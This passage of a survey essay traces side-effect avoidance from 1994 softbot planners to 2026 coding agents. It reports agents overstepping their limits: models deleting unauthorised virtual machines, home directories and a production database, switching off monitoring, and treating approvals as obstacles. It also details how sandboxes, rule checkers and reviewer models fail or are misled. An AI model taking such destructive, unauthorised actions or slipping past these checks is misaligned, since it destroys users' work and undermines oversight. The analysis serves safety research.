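Some recent work on agents that use software tools uses explicit permissions instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares each change an agent makes with a list of permitted changes, and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Both approaches are closer to the 1994 constraints than to a general penalty on change.

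### Constraints and penalties compared

| Method | Who lists what matters | Limit or price | Baseline | Unlisted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't-disturb | The user | Hard limit, above the goal | Starting state, checked after every action | Not covered |
| Restore | The user | Duty, below the goal | Starting state, checked at the end | Not covered |
| Reachability, attainable utility and future tasks | Nobody, though the designer chooses the measure | Price | Usually inaction, from the start or step by step | Covered if the model represents them and the measure detects them |
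| Locked features | A person, when asked | Hard limit, with exceptions | Current value of each locked feature | Covered if the agent is unsure about the feature |
| Learned penalties | People, through feedback | Below the task, within the slack | None needed | Covered once feedback reveals them |

The thesis example shows a benefit and a drawback of penalizing side effects rather than forbidding them. Suppose giving the new text the right name earns 10 points, each command subtracts 1, and losing the old text counts as a deviation of 0.5, which is multiplied by the penalty weight β. The destructive rename scores 9 − 0.5β, and the plan with a backup scores 8. If β is more than 2, the agent makes the backup even though nobody mentioned the old text. If β is lower, it destroys the thesis to avoid one extra command. A don't-disturb constraint on readable files would rule out the destructive rename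 no matter how many commands it avoided.

Constraints can also cover harms that a reachability measure misses. With γ = 1, relative reachability does not penalize briefly exposing a private file, unless the model's state includes who has read it. A don't-disturb constraint on privacy forbids the exposure.

The 1994 constraints use the baseline that causes interference, but the planner that implements them avoids the problem because it tests only the effects of its own actions. It gives the softbot no reason to stop a colleague from deleting a file. Taken literally, though, the definition requires every protected condition to stay true after each step, no matter whose actions would change it. A softbot that satisfied this definition in a shared directory would have to prevent its colleagues from deleting their own files.

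## Side effects return to classical planning, 2021 to 2022

Research on penalizing side effects in reinforcement learning led a few planning researchers to examine whether classical goals also fail to rule them out. Two of them reported preliminary work at a workshop in 2021, and Klassen and colleagues published the full method in "Planning to Avoid Side Effects" the next year. Their planner can take a list of things that other agents might want to do afterwards and look for the plan that interferes with them least, so it doesn't need a list of conditions to protect.

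They assume that one agent carries out its whole plan before anyone else acts. They compare this to roommates who cook separately in a shared kitchen, where each should leave it usable for whoever comes next.

### Three measures

A side effect, in their definition, is any change that the goal did not explicitly ask for. They count side effects in three ways:

- **Fluent side effect:** a fact is true at the end of the plan and was false at the start, or the reverse, and the goal did not ask for the change.
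- **Goal side effect:** another agent could have reached a certain goal before the plan, but can't reach it afterwards.
- **Policy side effect:** another agent's policy would have reached its goal before the plan, but fails afterwards, even if some other route to the goal remains.

For the second and third measures, the designer lists possible goals or policies and gives each a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of those it blocks. If each weight is the probability that a particular agent will act next with a particular goal, the lowest-scoring plan is the least likely to obstruct the next agent.

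The thesis example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a co-author may later want to print the old text, which they would do by printing thesis.txt.

| Plan | Changed facts | Blocked goals | Failed policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename and lose the old thesis | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Back up, then rename | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Both plans remove the name draft.txt from the new text and the name thesis.txt from the old text. The destructive plan also makes the old text unreadable, while the careful plan names it backup.txt. The first measure counts each of these last two effects as one changed fact, so it can't distinguish the loss of a thesis from a new file name, but the second measure can. The third also records that the co-author's usual command now prints the wrong text, which would happen under any plan that carries out the order.

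A blocked goal makes every policy for that goal fail, but a policy can fail while its goal remains reachable.

### The truck that leaks oil

In the paper's main example, a robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals.

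The truck can also clean up to three squares. Cleaning the right ones lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a different path. The beaver still can't reach the wood. This plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

### Making the planner pay

Klassen and colleagues translate each problem into an ordinary planning problem with action costs, so that an existing planner can solve it. To minimise changed facts, the translation works like this:

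1. The agent's original actions cost nothing, and can run only before a new action called *end*.
2. The *end* action becomes available once the original goal is true.
3. After *end*, the planner must mark every fluent that is not part of the goal. A check is free but requires the fluent to have its original value. A cross costs 1 and requires the value to have changed.
4. The new goal is that *end* has run and every one of these fluents has a mark.

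The optimal plan is therefore the one with the fewest crosses. In the thesis example, seven fluents are outside the goal, so either plan ends with four checks and three crosses. The planner could make seven marks in 5,040 orders, so the researchers fix one order in advance.

Policies need a different test. If another agent plans to take three steps, the translator uses regression to find the conditions under which all three steps would reach the goal, the last two would, the last one would, or the goal is already true. If any of these conditions holds, the planner can use a check action, which carries no penalty. Otherwise it must use a cross action, which does.

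Goals are harder because the planner doesn't know in advance how the other agent would reach them. An action called *clone* saves a copy of the state after the truck has finished. The planner then acts as the beaver and tries to reach the tree, records the result, resets the state and tries the next goal. In effect, it has to solve every listed problem as well as its own. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues proved in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that all three translations lead to plans with the lowest possible score.

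### Fewer changes, more harm

They tested the method on the wildlife problem and on adapted competition problems about aircraft, floor-painting robots and hoists in a warehouse. They chose settings in which agents could easily obstruct each other. In six of the 12 problems, neither ordinary planning nor either of the other two methods below blocked a listed goal. The table shows five of the other six, with results in the order ordinary, fluent-preserving and goal-preserving:

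| Problem | Changed facts (first two only) | Blocked goals | Planning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.5, 20.2, 38.0 |
| Floortile-a | 6, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 16.9, 56.4 |
| Floortile-c | 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 18.5, 97.2 |
| Storage-c | 14, 10 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 7.0, 16.2 |
| Storage-c3 | 14, 10 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 163.5, 53.7 |

In the wildlife problem, minimising the number of changed facts didn't help the animals at all, because a clean square counts the same whether or not it lies on an animal's path.

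In floortile-a, minimizing the number of changed facts made things worse. Robots in these problems can't stand on painted tiles. Suppose a passage is two tiles wide, and a robot that starts on the left tile has to paint the right one. Returning to the left tile changes the fewest facts because the robot ends where it began, but this closes the passage to other robots, which could previously have passed on the right. Stopping elsewhere would change more facts but leave the passage open. Counting changes treats all facts as equally important and ignores their combined effects.

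Storage-c3 is storage-c with extra objects that are irrelevant to the task. Each extra object adds facts to mark, so the time to find a fluent-preserving plan rose from 7 seconds to more than 160.

The policy measure seems to offer the best balance of protection and planning time. Excluding the two padded copies of storage-c, ordinary plans broke 40 of the 52 listed policies, fluent-preserving plans broke 33, and policy-preserving plans broke 11. In the wildlife problem, the planner took 6.5 seconds to find a plan that broke only one policy. Blocking a goal would also have broken a policy, so that plan blocked at most one of the three goals. It therefore protected as many goals as the goal-preserving plan and took about a sixth of the time to find. Part of the time difference may come from the different planner that the goal translation needed. The designer also has to know how the other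 agents intend to act, which is a demanding requirement.

Klassen and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and point out several limits. The method considers only what others can do immediately after the plan, ignores longer sequences of goals, and doesn't allow other agents to act at the same time. The model must contain the relevant facts, such as whether a vase is broken. Protecting the listed goals could also lead a robot to disrupt goals that nobody listed, and a malicious user could reverse the method to obstruct people.

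### An overlooked topic

According to the 2022 paper, underspecified objectives seem to be "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature". The paper does not cite Weld and Etzioni, although their paper appeared at the same conference 28 years earlier. It does cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which cites them.

The two papers start from the same problem, a goal that doesn't mention damage the planner can predict. Both use oil as an example, and Weld and Etzioni began with a robot that leaves an oil slick on a highway. A fluent-preserving planner behaves much like one with a restore constraint on every fact and its negation. Both planners compare the final state with the starting state and exempt changes that the goal requires.

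They disagree about what to do about it. The planning times reported in 2022 suggest that Weld and Etzioni had good reason not to search for the best plan. But optimising would keep the softbot from choosing uncompress over zcat when it can't compress the file again, a mistake their two-phase method can make.

The 2022 method has no equivalent of a don't-disturb constraint. The planner checks only the final state, so temporary harm carries no penalty. It also never refuses an order. If the only available plan destroys everyone's work, the agent carries it out because no other plan has a lower score. This is a serious omission for a softbot with access to irreplaceable files.

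The main advance by Klassen and colleagues is to represent what other agents are trying to do. Weld and Etzioni had noted that their own agent had no such representation of other users. The claim that planning researchers had neglected the topic is fair, but the central problem had already been stated precisely and partly solved.

### Goals for models that nobody wrote

Klassen and colleagues expected the problem to grow as programs learned planning models from data. In their companion paper on learned models, Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which a person might write an incomplete goal:

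1. They don't realise that the side effect is possible.
2. They misunderstand a fluent, for example how little an object must be to count as *small*.
3. They don't know which fluents the model contains.
4. The model has no fluent for the side effect.
5. The model wrongly rules the side effect out.
6. They expect the planner to fill the gaps with common sense.

Someone who receives a learned model doesn't have to think about most of these things, as they would if they built the model by hand. But a general-purpose learned model might include far more facts than its user would think to mention, which would let a planner detect side effects the user missed.

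The paper calls for safety benchmarks, because the usual competition problems assume that the goal is complete. It also suggests having software watch for side effects while a plan runs. Another option is to show the user several different plans. The user might spot a danger that the model can't represent, but they would have to read the plans.

### Other people's rewards

The same group applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Most earlier penalties protected the agent's own future abilities, which doesn't always protect anyone else's. For example, a tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter one can't.

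Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore gave the agent an extra reward when it finishes in a state s′:

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the future reward others could expect from s′, and P(V) is its probability. The agent multiplies its own reward by α₁, so the two "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the balance between selfish and selfless behaviour. This formula rewards helping as well as avoiding harm. To remove the reward for helping, the designer can replace V(s′) with the lower of V(s′) and the value of V at the start.

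Another version covers agents that act at the same time. A worker who carries a shared tool around all day delays everyone else, even if they put it back in the evening. The 2022 planner would find no side effect in this case. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the approach as a way for agents to respect people with different values.

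### Changing what people believe

An agent can also do harm by changing what someone knows. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) introduced the term "epistemic side effects" for unintended changes to knowledge or beliefs. A robot that rearranges a cupboard may leave its owner with a false belief about where the plates are. Changing a password can mean that someone no longer knows it. True beliefs can be harmful too, as when a robot reveals a surprise party.

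The following year, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, tested a robot in a simulated kitchen. A person who couldn't see inside closed cupboards or watch the robot used the kitchen after it. The table shows the reward the person lost because of the robot:

| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot allows for what the person can't see |
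|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person wants utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person wants dishes and checks only one cupboard | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot in the second column moved everything to the cupboard nearest the person's route, which would help only someone who knew the things were there. The robot in the last column put things back where the person expected them, walked around the sign instead of knocking it over, and closed the cupboard so that the person wouldn't find and eat the food.

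These tests are small, and the researchers wrote the human policies by hand. Restore constraints on the items' positions, the upright sign and the closed door would probably have produced the same behaviour. Restoring things often preserves people's beliefs about them, but someone has to think of the constraints. The reward method also has a gap, because it discourages a false belief only if the belief leaves the person worse off.

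Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, brought the idea back to symbolic planning. They used a translation that turns statements such as "Alice believes that the file is public" into fluents, then added preferences about them. For instance, a planner could prefer that nobody else learn a new password. Such preferences address a harm that reversibility tests miss. In problems with eight agents and 128 preferences, the planner satisfied 112 to 118 when it preferred that agents not rule things out. It did less well with preferences for true beliefs, satisfying 37 to 63 of a possible 64.

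### Tidiness at a price, 2025 and 2026

The 2022 planner ignores plan length. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) takes it into account by minimising action costs plus ω times the number of facts that differ between the start and the end. In one satellite problem, raising the cost from 9 to 12 cut the number of changed facts from 8 to 3. But this method gives a worse result in the thesis example. Both plans change the same number of facts, so the planner chooses the one with fewer steps, which destroys the old text.

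Their exact translation checks every fact at the end, as in 2022. It solved at most 138 of 1,847 standard problems, while ordinary planning solved 948. A faster version, which solved up to 893, adds a penalty for each departure from the starting state as it happens and keeps the penalty even if the agent later reverses the change. This version can discourage side effects, but it gives the agent no reason to undo them. For example, if a softbot has uncompressed a file, compressing it again adds another action to the plan without removing the penalty.

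Talukder and colleagues, whose courteous robots also plan for one another's tasks, criticise the 2022 method for considering a single given future goal per agent. This isn't quite right, because the beaver has two possible goals and the weights can represent probabilities. The more important difference is that their robots count the extra effort when a task becomes harder. The 2022 measure doesn't count a truck that turns the raccoon's short walk into a long detour, because the raccoon can still reach its goal.

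## Language-model agents that run commands

Programs that choose their own Unix commands are now everyday tools. In OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the user describes a job in ordinary English. A large language model then picks a shell command, reads the output and picks another until the job is done. Rodney worked in much the same loop, but its designers had written down the effects of each of its forty or so commands. A language-model agent has no such list and can run any program on the machine, including ones it writes itself.

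This removes the basis of the 1994 violation test, which compares an action's listed effects with each constraint before the planner accepts the action. However, a language model can recognise many harms that nobody listed. For example, it can infer that a folder called thesis-final probably matters to someone, even without a constraint about theses. It is still difficult to make the model act on such inferences every time.

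### Training a model to leave its user's work alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) points out that short requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data. For example, `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, and `git reset --hard` discards changes that the user has not yet saved in the version-control program Git. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had the same problem when a user told it to free disk space.

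OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across edits the user had made during the job. For example, if a user changes a line in a file the agent is repairing, the agent may undo the unfamiliar change to get back to the version it expects. So the trainers added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

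OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next Codex model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the following model, adds instructions for the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before it continues. Like the robot constitutions, such instructions influence the model without binding it.

The training covers a case that the 1994 definition leaves out. A don't-disturb constraint protects only what was true at the start, so it would not protect a line the user typed ten minutes later.

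By 2026 OpenAI was also training agents to clean up after long sessions by undoing their own changes and keeping the user's. This is close to a restore constraint, but with a different baseline. An agent that returned every file to its starting state would erase whatever the user had done since. These are the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where 1 is perfect:

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
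|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reverts perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex seems to do well in the first row and very poorly in the other two. Leaving other people's changes alone is apparently much easier than telling them apart from the model's own during a cleanup, and even GPT-5.5 often failed to tell them apart.

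OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 family, whose three models are called Sol, Terra and Luna. Earlier models had received extra prompts telling them to be cautious. For GPT-5.6, the company relied on training instead, because it wanted the models to work more independently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for a test that plants user changes and data in the agent's way:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
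|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids overwriting | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The second row is more informative, because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score in the first, just as it would satisfy every don't-disturb constraint. If both rows cover the same runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, and in another 39% it left the data alone but failed the task. The test is deliberately hard, so users would not see these rates in ordinary work. But the results show that training does not rule out destructive commands, though it makes them less likely.

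### What OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, published on 26 June 2026, reported that the new models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes taking actions nobody had asked for, although OpenAI described the rates as low. It also reported that Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites.

The full card followed on 9 July and described how OpenAI had tested for this. Its researchers took records of coding sessions inside the company, cut them off partway and had Sol continue. Running Sol's commands would have changed real systems, so a second model predicted what each command would return, using a copy of the original code. When a judge compared a genuine session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the genuine one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

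A monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and the company saw a similar increase when its own staff used the model. It thought the causes included Sol's greater persistence and a loose reading of instructions, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

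A planner with don't-disturb constraints assumes that it may do anything its list of constraints doesn't forbid, which is safe only if the list is complete. People who ask for help with a messy office expect the helper to assume that it may not shred papers unless they say so.

In one case from the company's own use, someone authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code, then later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. This repeats the core-dump mistake, in which the agent makes other objects fit a request that identified particular ones. Under Rodney's find-out label, the search would simply have failed.

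### The deletions of July 2026

Within days of the release, users reported their own losses. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* describes two. The technology investor Matt Shumer said that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos, who was using Full Access mode, wrote that Sol "just deleted my entire production database".

Neither Shumer nor Lemos seems to have asked for this. According to Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a blog post that collects the reports, Shumer had given the agent a cleanup task, and Lemos's agent had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests". Full Access mode removes the limits that normally restrict an agent's commands or make it ask first. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* contrasts this with a chatbot, whose bad answers usually do nothing until a person acts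 on them. The Unix Consultant was likewise safer than Rodney because a person had to act on its answers.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sottiaux said the deletions were most common when users had turned on full access and had neither a sandbox nor automatic review. The model would try to redefine HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, and would then delete the real home directory by mistake.

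It is an easy mistake to make. In a Unix shell, the line

`HOME=/tmp/job ./build`

changes HOME only while the program build is running. On the next line, HOME means the user's own directory again. An agent that now runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` to clear up its temporary files will delete the user's documents, photographs and settings.

This explains Shumer's loss better than Lemos's, since a production database isn't normally stored in a developer's home directory. Sottiaux's words "most commonly" allow for other causes.

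The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but accepted that they should not happen even in the unprotected mode. The company promised to steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that it also planned to change the standing instructions that developers' software sends to the model. Vaughan notes that a Codex update on 16 July blocked more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons for rejecting commands.

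OpenAI had made more fixes by August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse variables such as HOME for temporary files, stronger checks on risky deletions, and further safety training. The target of a deletion command is now also checked before the command runs, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

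The problem affected more than one company. In late August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that Sebastien Guillemot, tired of agents leaving junk in the temporary directory, had asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder and delete it afterwards. Claude decided to have a fresh copy of itself check the script for dangers. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the safety test and deleted 700 GB of data, including a week's work.

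Newer models seem to be safer. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. But complaints have continued. In an unconfirmed report titled *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, a Codex user blamed GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. By default, the sandbox for Codex commands on a user's own computer lets them change files only in the current project and blocks network access. The agent can choose any command, but the operating system blocks any forbidden change. If Shumer's agent had been in such a sandbox, the system would have stopped it from deleting files outside the project.

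Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Once it is on, shell commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory, and any directories the user adds. They can still read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user forbids it. These limits apply only to shell commands and the processes they start, so Claude's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

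A sandbox is much like a don't-disturb constraint on everything outside the project. It holds after every action and takes priority over the goal. It is stronger than the 1994 version in one way, because nobody has to describe what each command does. The operating system checks each change as a program tries to make it, so a deletion inside a Python script fails just as `rm` would.

A sandbox restricts which locations an agent can access, but it can't enforce a condition such as the rule that every file must be on disk or on tape. If both versions of the thesis are in the project folder, the sandbox permits the rename that destroys the old one. It also blocks harmless changes outside that folder. If the user lets the agent connect to a remote database, the sandbox can limit which machine the agent contacts, but it doesn't distinguish a request to read a record from a request to delete it.

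A sandbox also intervenes later than Weld and Etzioni's planner, which rejected a harmful plan before carrying out any of it. The sandbox stops the agent at the forbidden step, when the job may be half done.

### Asking for approval

An agent that needs to go beyond its sandbox can ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the two controls as working together, with approvals covering actions outside the sandbox's limits. An approval lets a file's owner grant an exception, which the 1994 constraints did not allow.

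OpenAI also trains its models to ask for confirmation before certain actions, even when they could technically act without it. In OpenAI's tests, Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general.

Approvals depend on people reading what they approve. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that when an agent interrupts too often, some users approve commands they don't fully understand or switch to full access. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with the word python, which permits almost anything, including deleting files. One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

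The researchers had a second agent decide whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. This reviewer approves or denies each action based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely damage. The researchers kept the two roles separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish the job and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

They illustrate the result with 10,000 actions:

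- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. The denials work like the refuse repair in the 1994 planner, except that the reviewer also gives a reason, which helps the agent find another way.

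The safety results are good, but the reviewer still misses some unsafe actions. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent was too eager, for example by doing something irreversible. It also caught 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to try to make the agent run hostile code or send out secrets or other data. Across all types of attack, including destructive deletions, it caught 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the misses were not very serious.

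Unlike the violation test, the reviewer needs no list of protected conditions. It can see that deleting a year of results is bad even if nobody wrote a rule about results. But testers managed to mislead it into approving commands, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox. It can also misjudge whether a job is finished. Vaughan mentions a complaint from April about an agent that was rewriting a Python project in the language Go. The agent concluded that the new version was complete enough and deleted the project, with the reviewer's approval. (Vaughan blames GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI didn't release that model until June.)

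### Rules that test each command

A rule checker compares every command with a list of forbidden patterns before it runs. This looks like the closest relative of the violation test, but the simplest checkers examine the text of a command instead of its effects. Suppose the only copy of the old thesis is in a folder called papers, and a checker blocks any command that contains `rm -rf`:

| Command | What happens to the old thesis | Checker |
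|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf papers` | Deleted | Blocks it |
| `find papers -delete` | Deleted | Allows it |
| `mv draft.txt papers/thesis.txt` | Overwritten | Allows it |
| `python tidy.py` | Depends on the program | Allows it |
| `rm -rf build` | Nothing | Blocks it |

The checker stops one of the three commands that certainly destroy the thesis, and also stops a harmless one. A designer can add more patterns, as OpenAI did in July, but there are endless ways to write a deletion.

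Checking the target of a deletion is better. Before the command runs, the checker replaces variables such as HOME with their values and works out which directory the command would remove. It can then compare that directory with a list of protected ones. This is much closer to the 1994 test because it checks an effect of the command, namely that everything in the directory will stop existing. The checker could also return a condition, as the violation test did, and allow the deletion only if a recent backup exists.

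That works for `rm`, whose effects are simple, but it can work for `python tidy.py` only if the checker can predict what the program will do, and no checker can do that for every program. If an agent acts only through a fixed set of tools, such as "issue refund" or "delete record", designers can describe each tool's effects once, as Rodney's designers did for Unix commands, and test every call against formal constraints. However, the agent can then do only what those tools allow.

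A model could also predict a command's effects, much as OpenAI's simulator predicted the results of Sol's commands. A guard could then check those predictions against the user's constraints before the command ran. This approach would cover far more commands than hand-written descriptions do, but it would lose the 1994 guarantee because a wrong prediction could let a harmful command through.

### Checkpoints and undo

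The remaining defence is to accept that some bad commands will run and reduce the harm they cause. In *GoEX* (2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than before. They proposed a system that lets a language model act first and gives the user a way to undo the action. Some actions can't be undone, so the system also limits the damage an agent could do.

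The idea soon appeared in products. In September 2025 Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, which save the code before each edit so that the user can return to it. At launch they covered Claude's own edits but not changes made by shell commands, so they could not restore a file deleted with `rm`. Anthropic advised people to use version control as well.

Saving a copy, or checkpoint, before every risky step is like applying the evade repair to everything at once. That repair depended on an accurate description of copying, which the softbot group never managed to write. A checkpoint doesn't need this description because ordinary software makes the copy, without the agent having to reason about it.

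Restoring a checkpoint, like restoring the starting state, can remove edits that someone else has made in the meantime. Letting an agent undo its own actions is riskier still. In another incident, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error.

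Backups also have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Copies kept in Shumer's home directory would have disappeared with the originals. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file once an agent has sent it to someone else.
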